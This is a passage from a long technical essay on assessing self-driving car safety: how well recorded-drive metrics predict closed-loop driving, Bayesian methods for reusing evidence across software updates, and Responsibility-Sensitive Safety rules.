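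Much less data is lost if the policies differ at only a few steps. With five such steps in a drive, the factor is 1.6, so most of the data remain usable.

Weighting recorded drives cannot account for a manoeuvre that the old policy had no chance of making, because no recorded drive contains it. This is a serious limitation for driving software that always makes the same decision in the same situation. Each step's weighting factor is then either one or zero, so a drive counts only if both versions agree at every step, which means the change made no difference to that drive. If the versions agree at 99% of steps, independently, and there are ten steps per second, about 37% of ten-second drives count, but only one in 23,000 drives of 100 seconds.

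Perhaps for these reasons, reweighting has played little part in testing driving software. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) notes that such methods have high variance in complex settings and that researchers have not yet adapted them to environments as complicated as a driving simulator.

### How well recordings predicted driving, 2018 to 2023

Researchers have mostly scored new software on recordings more simply, by measuring how far its decisions depart from the human driver's. Codevilla and colleagues tested whether such scores predict good driving, using a design that many later studies copied. They trained 45 models in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, varying the training data, network and training method. Each model controlled only the steering, while an automated expert controlled the throttle and brakes. The researchers measured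 each model's steering error on recordings of the expert, then let the model drive 25 trips in a simulated town absent from its training data.

Among the better half of the models, the correlation between steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 none. When the recordings included deliberate disturbances to the steering, the correlation rose to 0.54. With two extra cameras pointing 30 degrees to either side, it rose to 0.77. Both changes add images similar to those the cameras would record after the model made a small error, so the higher correlations are what we would expect from the arithmetic of growing errors.

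Two of the models had similar average steering errors on the recordings, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. On the recordings, these wrong turns showed up as a brief, large error in a bend, which had little effect on the average.

Five years later, *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) reported something worse than a weak correlation. It tested planners on nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of real driving. nuPlan's open-loop score measures how closely a planner predicts the human driver's path over eight seconds. For the closed-loop score, the planner drives for 15 seconds in a simulation of the same scene and is scored on collisions, progress, comfort and whether it follows the rules. The table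 gives results from 1,118 scenes, on scales from 0 to 100, with simulated traffic that reacts to the car.

| Planner | Method | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Learned | 86 | 54 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 82 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 64 | 72 |
| IDM | Rules for following the car ahead | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules, with a short simulation of each option | 42 | 92 |
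| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed, with learned corrections after two seconds | 84 | 92 |
| Replay of the human driver | None | 100 | 80 |

The planners that best predicted the human driver generally drove worst. In one scene, the planner IDM stayed on the road but chose a different lane from the human driver. It therefore scored poorly on the open-loop test, which compares a planner's output with the recorded drive. Another planner, PDM-Open, predicted the human's lane, but when it drove, its small errors accumulated until it left the road.

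PDM-Closed and PDM-Hybrid drive equally well in simulation, yet PDM-Hybrid's open-loop score is twice as high. The simulator uses only the first two seconds of each plan to steer the car, and PDM-Hybrid's plans differ from PDM-Closed's only after that point, so the higher score reflects no difference in how the car drives.

The last row of the table is the most telling for the reuse of recordings. When the simulator replays the human driver's path among other vehicles that also repeat their recorded movements, the score is 94. When those vehicles react instead, it falls to 80. The recorded path was a good response to the traffic of that day, and it suits slightly different traffic less well. (The reacting vehicles follow simple rules, so some of the drop may come from their own unnatural driving.)

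The planners in the public nuPlan competition followed the same pattern. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) reports that learned planners did relatively well in the open-loop part, while the best closed-loop planner was mostly rule-based.

Software can do well on recordings without any information about the road. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) describes a small network that receives the car's own speed and past path but no camera or lidar data. On nuScenes, a widely used collection of drives in Boston and Singapore, its average error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used those sensors.

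Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, removed the car's past path from the inputs because they worried that it gave away too much of the answer. Their version used only speed, acceleration, turning angle and a command such as "turn left". Over three seconds, its planned positions were on average 0.35 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 metres for the best version of VAD and 0.46 metres for the best version of UniAD, two prominent planners that use cameras. When they replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, its object detection failed completely but its plans hardly changed. When they set VAD's speed input to 100 metres per second, its plans became absurd.

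The explanation is mostly in the data. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead, and a car going straight usually continues to do so. They also found that the planned path crossed the edge of the road in 2.93% of cases for the network without cameras and 1.59% for UniAD, a difference that the usual error measure did not show.

### Better recorded tests since 2024

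Those studies discredited a particular way of scoring recordings, not recordings in general. Dauner and a larger group went on to design a better one. *NAVSIM* (2024) describes a test that shows a planner a single recorded moment and asks for a plan covering the next four seconds. A simple simulation then moves the car along that plan while everyone else moves as they did in the recording. The planner need not copy the human driver. Its score is

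(no collision) × (stayed on the road) × (5 × safe gap + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12

where each term lies between 0 and 1, so hitting another vehicle or leaving the road reduces the score to zero.

The designers also removed scenes that were too easy. On the unfiltered recordings, a car that kept its speed and direction scored 79%, compared with 91% for human drivers. On the filtered recordings, the car scored 22% and the human drivers scored 95%.

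But the planner still makes only one decision per scene in this test. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes the test as open-loop, because the planner gets no feedback and the scene does not react. Cao and colleagues therefore added a second stage, which they call pseudo-simulation. For each recorded scene, they rendered about a dozen alternative scenes four seconds later, with the car up to two metres to either side and at various distances ahead. The planner continues from each one, and the result counts for more if the starting point is close to where its first plan would have taken it. This tests whether the planner can recover from its own small errors, and it requires 13 decisions per scene instead of the 80 in a full simulation.

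Cao and colleagues compared the results of a single-stage test and a two-stage test with closed-loop scores in nuPlan for 83 planners. The single-stage test had a correlation of 0.83 with the closed-loop scores. The two-stage test had a correlation of 0.89, which accounts for about 80% of the variation between planners. Older measures showed almost no correlation in the same comparison.

Recorded tests may predict driving less well when the simulator is unrelated to the recordings. Aich and colleagues tried several on 82 models in CARLA, on longer and busier routes than those of 2018. They scored driving by the share of the route completed, reduced by a penalty for each infraction. The correlations of two error measures with driving, about 0.65 in 2018, fell to 0.22 and 0.56. The NAVSIM score also predicted driving less well than it had in nuPlan. Aich and colleagues proposed giving errors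 more weight where the network's output seems uncertain. They judged uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its outputs varied. This weighting raised the correlation to 0.69, and using several separately trained networks raised it to 0.80. But on a remote-controlled model car in a pedestrian plaza, a plain average of the errors predicted the driving score better than the new measure did.

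*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison so far, using published results for planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in CARLA. For eight planners, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90, but with so few planners, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.5 to nearly 1. The closed-loop driving scores can also vary by about five points from one run to the next. The older measure, distance from the human driver's path, had no significant correlation with closed-loop driving scores in a set of seven planners.

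Of the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress along the route best predicted closed-loop driving, at 0.83, while collision avoidance, which matters more for safety, reached only 0.45. A planner called SafeDrive had the best collision result of the eight but came fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, which Bench2Drive penalises. They suggest that a planner which is slightly slow for four seconds loses about 2% of its progress score on a recording, but on a full route it may miss a green light, wait through the red, fall behind and run out of time. They also expect tests on recordings to score aggressive driving too highly. If a car cuts in sharply, the recorded vehicle behind continues as before, while a real driver might brake hard or swerve.

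Other comparisons from the past two years also show partial agreement between results on recordings and in simulated driving. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five planners on a more varied set of scenes than nuScenes. The network without cameras came last in both tests, so harder recordings do reveal the weakness of planning without cameras. But VAD had the smallest error on recordings, while UniAD drove best in simulation. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, concludes that NAVSIM-style scores are useful proxies for closed-loop tests but cannot replace them.

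These correlations are good enough to help researchers pick promising designs, but they are much weaker evidence that a car is safe. Most of them compare recordings with a simulator, and Cao and colleagues say they claim no correlation with driving on real roads. Their simulated vehicles follow simple rules, so the simulation leaves out most of what makes merging into traffic difficult.

The planners in these studies also differ widely in skill. The eight that Wang and colleagues compared completed between 16% and 70% of their routes without an infraction. A test that can rank such planners may be useless for comparing two software versions that both complete almost every trip, when one has a fatal fault that appears once in a million hours.

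### Which changes need new driving

The 2017 argument is the same for small and large changes to the planning software. But recordings can reveal a good deal about some changes if the old version was driving during the recording. Engineers can feed the recorded inputs to the new version and find the first moment at which it would have decided differently. Until then, both versions would have driven the car identically and met the same traffic, so the recording is equally good for both.

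Suppose a programmer tidies part of the planner's code without meaning to change how the car drives. She replays nine million hours of recordings and finds that every decision is the same. By the 3/n rule, she can be 95% confident that situations in which the two versions differ arise less than once in three million hours. The rewrite can cause a death only if such a situation arises. If all of these situations were fatal, the rewrite could still cause as many as one extra death per three million hours, about the human death rate. If one in a hundred were fatal, it could cause at most one extra death per 300 million hours.

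So the recorded hours keep much of their value here. The rewrite may have introduced a rare failure that the replay misses, but the original driving could have missed rare failures in the old version too. Both tests only put an upper limit on how common such failures are.

This reasoning holds only if the programmer did not adjust her code until it matched those same recordings, since a program could reproduce every recorded decision and still fail everywhere else. The replay must also reproduce the software's timing and its memory of the preceding seconds, because reacting a tenth of a second later changes how the planner drives.

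Suppose the company changes how its cars merge, and replay finds that the new version makes a different decision once every 1,000 hours. At each of these moments the recording stops being valid for the new version, and it becomes valid again only once the effects on traffic have died away. Suppose too that the company wants the change to add no more than one death per ten million hours. The new version makes 10,000 of these different decisions in that time, so at most one in 10,000 may end in a death. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 30,000 of them without a death, which would require 30 million hours in ordinary traffic. Replay doesn't reduce the hours needed on the road, but it identifies the situations that matter. If engineers can stage them realistically on a test track or in a simulator, they need 30,000 short tests instead of 30 million hours of mostly uneventful driving.

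Retraining a neural network changes almost all of its internal numbers at once. The new version may steer slightly differently at nearly every step, so the first difference would appear within a second or so of replay. Engineers could ignore differences below some limit, but they would have to show that those differences do not grow. The 2017 claim is therefore nearly right about using recordings to test a retrained policy. Whether the old version's safety record should still count as statistical evidence is a separate question.

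One result suggests that recordings may help more with successive versions of one planner than with unrelated planners. Researchers at Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, found that as they added data and computing power within a single family of networks, the error on recordings and the failure rate in closed-loop tests fell together along a predictable curve. Wang and colleagues, who describe this work, add that the relationship does not hold across different kinds of network. A company that retrains the same network on more data might therefore forecast its overall failure rate quite well from recordings. But the curve gives an average, and an update can improve the average while introducing a rare and deadly mistake.

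### Running new software silently

Engineers can also install a new version in cars already on the road and let it make decisions without acting on them, while a person or the previous version drives. People in the industry often call this shadow mode, which is Tesla's name for it. *Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Tesla uses it to collect data. When a car meets an unusual situation, it saves about a minute of data from its main sensors. Engineers or other software work out what was distinctive about the scene, and Tesla then turns on shadow mode in many cars to find and record similar scenes for training and testing.

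Silent running is good at finding rare scenes because the fleet is large. A million cars each driving an hour a day cover nine million hours in nine days. Silent running also tests the software on the car's own computer and on current roads, including roadworks that no old recording contains. If the new version overlooks a cyclist who is obvious a second later, engineers have found a sensing error without putting the cyclist at risk.

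Running the new version silently can also reveal some faults in the driving policy. If it would have braked hard with nothing ahead, and the driver carried on without trouble, the braking would probably have been unnecessary. But because the car never actually braked, the test can't show whether the car behind would have stopped in time.

That limitation applies to every decision on which the silent version and the driver disagree. Suppose the silent version would have indicated and begun to edge left while the driver stayed in her lane. The man behind her in the left lane never saw an indicator, so his behaviour does not show whether he would have eased off or closed up. The silent version also never has to deal with its own mistakes, because the driver controls where the car goes, however badly the software would have steered. Silent running is in effect an open-loop test on very recent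 recordings, and a policy that would drift off the road within seconds may look fine.

A new version running silently will disagree with a human driver almost at once, because no software drives exactly like a person. Many of these disagreements will be harmless or the driver's own fault. If the previous version is driving instead, disagreements may be rare enough for engineers to examine each one, and they can use the fleet to measure how often disagreements occur before the new version controls any car.

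## Whether evidence from one version can count for the next

Suppose a company's cars have driven 275 million miles without a death, spread evenly over 100 versions of the software. If all those miles count, the company can be 95% confident that its vehicles are no more deadly than human drivers. If only the newest version's 2.75 million miles count, it can be only 3% confident.

### All or nothing

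Discarding the miles driven by earlier versions means treating each new version as if a different company had written it. This assumes that the last version's record is no help in predicting how the next will drive, which is hard to believe when a programmer has changed only a few lines.

Pooling the miles assumes that no update raised the death rate. If that is wrong, the pooled record still puts an upper limit on the average rate across the 100 versions, but it is weak evidence about the version now on the road. The newest version could be 100 times as deadly as a human driver and still have a 5% chance of driving its 2.75 million miles without killing anyone.

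Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao write in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) that assessors often choose one of these two extremes. Rules in other industries seem to offer something in between. European railways ask whether a new system is "globally at least equivalent" to the old one, and American regulators ask whether a medical device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one. But these rules do not specify how much an assessor's belief in equivalence should count once new evidence comes in.

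### Conservative Bayesian inference

In Bayesian statistics, an assessor's starting belief, or prior, gives a probability to every possible death rate. Hardly anyone can honestly specify their beliefs in that much detail. The details have little effect when there are plenty of data, but they can largely determine the answer when the record contains no deaths or only one.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only beliefs she can defend, such as "I am 90% sure that the vehicle meets its design goal". Infinitely many complete priors are consistent with that belief. The method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test results, so any other consistent prior would give at least as much confidence. Engineers had used the method for systems such as nuclear protection software before *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*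 (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to cars.

In their example, the company wants to show that its vehicle is no more deadly than a human driver, whose rate RAND puts at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (p). It designed the vehicle to be a hundred times safer, so its goal is 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles (ε). Before any road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle meets this goal. To find the least favourable prior, she has to assign the 90% and the remaining 10% to the death rates that most weaken the company's claim.

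The 90% must lie at or below the goal. The worst place for it is exactly at the goal, because a record without deaths is slightly less likely there than at any lower rate. The 10% can lie anywhere above the goal. It would support the company's claim if it lay between the goal and the human rate, and a short record without deaths would rule it out if it lay far above the human rate. The worst place for it is therefore just above the human rate, where the vehicle barely fails the requirement and is hardest to tell apart from a safe one.

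After n miles without a death, Bayes' theorem gives

confidence = 0.9e^(−εn) / (0.9e^(−εn) + 0.1e^(−pn))

Setting this equal to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln(19 × 0.1/0.9) / (p − ε) = 0.747 / (1.079 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

which agrees with the published figure. Without the prior, the requirement is 275 million miles.

The 69 million miles are weak evidence by themselves. A vehicle exactly as deadly as a human driver has a 47% chance of covering that distance without killing anyone. The driving raises the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%. If she had started only 10% confident that the vehicle met the goal, she would need 476 million miles. At about 50% she would need roughly RAND's 275 million, and at 95% she would need no road testing. The method therefore moves much of the burden of proof to whatever justified the initial 90%, which might be simulation, verification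 of the vehicle's backup systems, or the record of similar systems built in a similar way.

Under this prior, the assessor states no belief about rates below the goal, so no amount of driving can show that the vehicle is safer than its goal. A company using this prior could never prove Mobileye's thousandfold improvement.

### What one death does

After a single death, the probability of the driving record is also proportional to the death rate, so the worst place for the 90% moves from the goal to the lowest rate the assessor considers possible. Zhao and colleagues set this floor at 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, since tyres and engines can fail even if the software is perfect. A vehicle that safe would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence against a rate that low.

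After one death, the company would need about 1.56 billion miles in total under the formula, over twenty times the original 69 million. An ordinary statistical test that allows for one death needs 435 million miles. The prior therefore more than triples the required driving compared with the ordinary test, although it reduced it by three-quarters when there were no deaths.

That result depends heavily on the floor, which is little more than a guess. With a floor of 10⁻¹², the requirement is about 920 million miles, and with a floor of zero, no amount of further driving would be enough. If the assessor could instead place the 90% exactly at the goal, the requirement would be about 500 million miles.

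The published comparison overstates how many more miles the method needs than classical statistics. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that after one death the method needs 3.88 billion miles to show a rate of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, against 243 million by classical statistics. But 4.12 per billion is just the observed rate when one death occurs in 243 million miles, and that result gives only about 26% confidence that the true rate is no higher. A classical test at 95% confidence needs 1.15 billion miles, so the method needs about three times as many miles rather than the sixteen times implied by the published figures.

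A company whose car has killed someone will probably change the software before its cars drive another billion miles. The assessor must then decide how much the old version's driving record counts as evidence about the new version's safety.

### Two versions and one joint prior

The 2020 paper extends the method to a vehicle before and after a change. The assessor needs a joint prior, which assigns probabilities to pairs of death rates, one for the old version and one for the new. She states that she is 90% confident, as before, that the old version meets the goal, and that she has some degree of confidence that the new version is no worse.

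Suppose she is 99% confident of that. The least favourable joint prior has three parts:

- With probability 0.89, both versions are exactly at the goal.
- With probability 0.10, both are just above the human rate.
- With probability 0.01, the old version is almost perfect and the new one is just above the human rate.

If the old version has driven a miles and the new one b miles, all without a death, the confidence that the new version is at least as safe as a human driver is

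0.89e^(−ε(a+b)) / (0.89e^(−ε(a+b)) + 0.10e^(−p(a+b)) + 0.01e^(−pb))

A clean record on the old version helps to rule out the possibility that both versions are unsafe, but not the possibility that the update made a safe vehicle unsafe. An almost perfect old version would have had a clean record whether or not the update later introduced a fault. Only miles driven on the new version can make that second possibility less likely.

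The table shows the new miles required for 95% confidence. The first two rows of the last column match the published results. For the bottom row, Zhao and colleagues give around 170 million miles, a figure they apparently read off a graph.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed with no old record | New miles needed after 69 million clean old miles |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | None |
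| 99% | 79 million | 19 million |
| 95% | 112 million | 72 million |
| 90% | 144 million | 117 million |
| 80% | 194 million | 177 million |

If the assessor is certain that the update did no harm, each old mile counts as much as a new one, and the two can be pooled. If the assessor is 99% sure, the 69 million old miles reduce the number of new miles needed by 60 million. At 80%, the reduction is only 17 million.

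More miles driven by the old version cannot make up for doubt about the update. If the assessor is 80% sure that the update did no harm, even the most helpful old record leaves her no more than about 77% confident in the new version until it has driven some miles of its own. With these figures, old miles alone can be enough only if she is at least about 96% sure that the update did no harm. If she is 99% sure, about 93 million old miles would be enough.

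A very long clean record eventually counts against the new version. In the 99% case, once the old version has driven more than about 14 billion miles, the new version needs its own testing again. By then the old version looks much safer than its goal, and under the least favourable prior, an almost perfect vehicle is precisely the one that the update may have ruined.

In the bottom row, the new version needs 177 million miles even with the help of an old record, while the original vehicle needed only 69 million without one. According to Zhao and colleagues, this is not a reason to discard the old record, because the original vehicle had a 90% prior of its own. The new version has only an inherited prior, which guarantees only a 70% chance that it meets the goal. If the assessor has separate grounds for being 90% confident in the new version, she should include them.

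### A replacement that is probably better

The same problem arises when a company replaces a whole system. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider a new system that people believe is an improvement. Engineers have long used the failure history of old mechanical parts to assess new ones, but Littlewood and colleagues say that software makes this harder.

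An assessor can become overconfident if she applies her beliefs about the old vehicle unchanged to a better one, even though this seems cautious. Suppose she thought there was a 10% chance that the old vehicle was ten times as deadly as a human driver, and a 90% chance that it met the goal. If she keeps this prior for the new vehicle, 69 million miles without a death will make her more than 99.9% confident that it meets the goal, because a vehicle that deadly would almost certainly have killed someone. But the engineers may have improved the bad case only enough to bring its death rate just above the human rate. The new vehicle is then certainly no worse than the old one, yet the correct confidence after the same miles is only 95%. An improvement can therefore make a clean record less convincing, because a slightly unsafe vehicle is more likely than a very unsafe one to drive that far without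 killing anyone.

Later work lets an assessor use more kinds of belief. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, consider more general claims that one system improves on another. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, start from some confidence that the software has no faults. If an assessor has that confidence, the old system's operating record can strengthen claims about the new system while the new one has little record of its own.

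### The same software in new conditions

Evidence can also lose relevance when the software stays the same but the conditions change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a vehicle that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and will continue through spring and summer. They divide the driving into scenarios, which are short stretches of traffic, and count failures per scenario instead of deaths per mile. An assessor wants to show that fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000 ends in a failure. She is 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The second belief has some support in their example, because difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving but only 9% of summer driving.

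After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the paper's method gives 84.4% confidence. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, and further winter driving adds little. The paper estimates that 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so old evidence counts for roughly an eighth as much as new evidence. These figures are rough. The paper omits its proof, and the 84.4% looks slightly too high, since the single-vehicle formula gives about 83% for 200 summer scenarios alone.

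A change of season is also an easy case, because anyone can count rainy days and dark evenings and so find reasons to think that summer driving is no riskier. There is no comparable record for a software update, and the paper leaves updates to future work.

### Staged deployment

*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* describes a circular problem. Only large-scale deployment can remove the uncertainty about a vehicle's safety, but that uncertainty makes deployment hard to justify. One way out is to deploy in stages, starting with a few cars and adding more as safe miles accumulate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) turned this into a statistical method. According to Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, the method uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate the lowest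 chance of getting through a limited future period without a failure. The company can then choose a next stage short enough to keep the risk of failure acceptable.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives an explicit formula for such a lower limit. The table applies it to the prior used earlier, a 90% belief that the vehicle is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver.

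| Length of the next stage, compared with all clean miles so far | Lowest chance of no death in that stage |
|---|---|
| One-tenth | 99.6% |
| Equal | 97.4% |
| Ten times | 92.7% |

These limits hold while the total distance is well below 100 million miles. They depend only on the length of the next stage relative to the clean record so far, so a company can keep the risk of each stage roughly constant while its fleet grows exponentially. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule, an assessor with no prior knowledge would give only an even chance that a stage as long as the whole record so far will also be clean.

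The limit gives the company little assurance early on. Human drivers have a 97.4% chance of covering 2.4 million miles without a death. With stages of equal length, the guarantee is better than human performance only if each stage is longer than that, though the vehicle may be much safer than the guarantee shows.

These limits use a different worst-case prior from the 69-million-mile example. For a next stage of equal length, the prior places the doubtful 10% at a death rate low enough to explain the clean record but high enough to make a death in that stage fairly likely. Zhao and colleagues warn against using the worst case for one question to answer another, because the answer will be too optimistic.

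Staging works best if the software stays fixed. If the company updates its cars halfway through a stage, the limit does not apply to the new version unless the assessor has good reason to believe the update did no harm. The company therefore has to choose between fixing faults quickly and building up a record for one version.

### What the records leave out

Even a cautious calculation can mislead if the records lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that checks each driving plan and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it failed.

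Suppose the assessor has evidence about the monitor's total failure rate but none about the two kinds of failure separately. This gap makes no difference until the monitor fails. After one failure, a finite number of further decisions without a failure restores her confidence if the log does not identify which kind occurred. If the log does identify it, no number is enough in the worst case, because nothing rules out that good monitors never fail in that way.

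The assessor can avoid this problem if she has evidence that neither kind of failure can be arbitrarily rare. Even then, after about 9 × 10¹¹ failure-free decisions followed by one failure, she would need about 10¹³ more failure-free decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as she would calculate from the less detailed log. If the details are missing, Salako and Muhammad advise her to calculate the result for every possible mix of failures and use the lowest. They also say that their results apply only between significant software updates, unless the assessor uses a model that allows for change.

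All these calculations become less reliable if failures cluster. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao use a model in which one failure can make the next more likely. In the extreme case, a system either always succeeds or always fails during a test. If it fails 1% of the time overall, it has a 99% chance of a clean record, however long the test lasts. In the 2026 paper, if an assessor has any doubt that failures are independent, her worst-case confidence rises at first as the clean record grows, then falls back towards zero.

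### Extrapolating from past updates

A company might be able to use its history of updates to show that the next one will be safe. Engineers do this with software reliability growth models, which assume that each failure reveals a fault, that programmers try to fix it, and that the intervals between failures tend to lengthen as a result. The models fit a trend to the past intervals and predict the next interval.

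Deaths are too rare for such a model, so Zhao and colleagues used disengagements in their 2019 paper. A disengagement occurs when a test car hands control to its human driver or the driver takes over. Waymo had reported 528 of them to California over 51 months. The researchers had only monthly totals, so they placed the events at random within each month, then ran eight models on the data. Most of the models' predictions were systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic. Correcting each model for its own past errors brought the predictions much closer together, and the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles.

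A company can use that figure to plan its test programme, but not to decide whether its latest version is safe. The trend is an average over many updates, and any one of them may have made the car worse. If the latest update greatly raised the failure rate, the model would keep predicting improvement until the next failure came surprisingly early, which for deaths could still take millions of miles.

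Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger. A nervous driver may take over when nothing is wrong, while a real hazard may go unnoticed because luck prevented a crash. As the software improves, drivers tend to trust it more and watch it less closely, so disengagements may fall partly because drivers are missing hazards. And if regulators judged companies by disengagements, the companies would have a reason to reduce them whether or not that made the cars safer.

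Zhao and colleagues suggest that growth models might supply priors. The company would need to remove the spurious events from its records and show that predictions made with 99% confidence had been right about 99% of the time. Researchers have seldom checked these models at such high confidence levels.

### Can anyone justify the prior for learned software?

The main weakness of this approach is that nobody can read the internal numbers of a retrained neural network to see whether the new version is at least as safe as the old one. By contrast, a programmer who changes one rule in a conventional program can often explain which situations it affects. The calculation requires a probability close to 1 that the new version is at least as safe, and an assessor must be able to defend that probability with more than the hope that extra training data helped.

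Zhao and colleagues largely accept this. In 2019 they described supporting strong enough priors for autonomous vehicles as an unsolved problem, and in 2020 they said that an argument that every update is an improvement was "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible". Good development practice does not answer the question either. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the rate at which testers find defects, because available methods had not produced trustworthy results.

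A company can gather evidence about each update before releasing it. Zhao and colleagues suggest accelerated tests in simulators, libraries of situations that earlier versions handled correctly, and limits on what retraining may change. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer a template for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under this template, the company must show that the planned change is adequate, that engineers implement and install it correctly, and that the process around it is sound. Critics then list reasons to doubt each claim, and the company must answer them.

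A record of harmless updates can make it more reasonable to believe that the next one will be harmless, but turning that record into a number is difficult. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300 harmless updates in a row, or nearly six years of weekly releases, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its updates do harm. It would also have to know that each update was harmless, and deaths are far too rare to reveal that. At best, it could compare injury rates between successive releases.

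Another reply is to depend less on the learned software. Many designs include a simpler safety system that monitors the main one and can, for example, bring the car to a safe stop. If this system contains no learned parts, engineers can verify it by conventional methods and leave it unchanged when they retrain the rest. The assessor can then base the prior mainly on the unchanged part. But the safety system's success rate depends on the situations that the learned software gets the car into. A monitor that reliably caught the old version's mistakes may miss the new version's, so miles driven with the old version do not automatically count as evidence for the new one.

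## Proof and redundancy in place of mileage

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed two arguments for a self-driving car's safety that would replace most of the billion hours of test driving. For the driving policy, they wrote a set of rules and proved that a car that follows them never causes a crash. For sensing, which engineers can test on recordings, they divided the work among several subsystems so that each has a much easier target.

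### The safe following distance

The rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), express five pieces of ordinary driving advice mathematically. Drivers should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, insist on the right of way, or rush past places they can't see into, and they should avoid a crash whenever they can do so without causing another. The rules are modeled on the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care not to harm others.

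The simplest case is one car following another on a single-lane road. The rear car is far enough back if it could stop in time when several things go badly at once. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows for. The rear car takes a moment to respond, accelerates during that moment, and then brakes only as hard as the model requires. The smallest safe gap is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

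or zero if this comes out negative. Here v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, b is the weakest braking it may then use, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the front car. The first three terms are the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car travels.

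The paper proposes that regulators choose the values. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15 metres while responding and another 96 metres while braking. The front car stops in 56 metres. So the safe gap is 55 metres, or 1.8 seconds of driving, which is close to the two-second rule that Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* page uses to introduce the formula.

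### Why the proof works

When the gap is smaller than d, the situation counts as dangerous and the rear car must make a "proper response". During the response time, it must not accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stopped car must not set off while the gap is unsafe.

The proof is by induction. If the gap is safe now, it must shrink to d before the rear car can hit the front one, and at that moment the rear car begins the proper response. The distance d is defined to be long enough for the response to end without a collision, whatever the front car does within the assumed limits. The response ends with either a safe gap or a stationary rear car, which then waits for a safe gap. The next stretch of driving therefore starts from a safe situation, and the same reasoning applies to every stretch that follows.

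This approach avoids the closed-loop problem. Engineers only have to assume limits on what other drivers can do, instead of predicting how those drivers will react to a bold merge or tracing its effects a minute later.

With many vehicles around, the car works out its limits for each one separately and obeys the strictest. This works only because the definitions don't require the front car to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind. If they did, it might have to accelerate for one vehicle and brake for another. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) summarises the rule for roads with several lanes, under which two vehicles are in a dangerous situation only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the definitions to junctions, pedestrians and hidden areas, and prove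 that nobody would collide if all road users followed the rules.

### Blame and deaths

Some human road users break the rules, so the useful part of the theorem is its guarantee that a single car that follows them will not be to blame for a crash, as the rules define blame. The billion-hour figure, by contrast, was about deaths, whoever caused them.

An example from the paper shows the difference. A pedestrian is waiting at a red light at a crossing, and a car approaches on green. The car may assume that she will stay on the pavement and can pass at normal speed. If she steps out when it is too close to stop, it may kill her, and under the rules it is not responsible. Human death rates include people who die this way. Mobileye says on its methodology page that its goal for the driving policy is "zero events", but this covers only crashes that the car causes.

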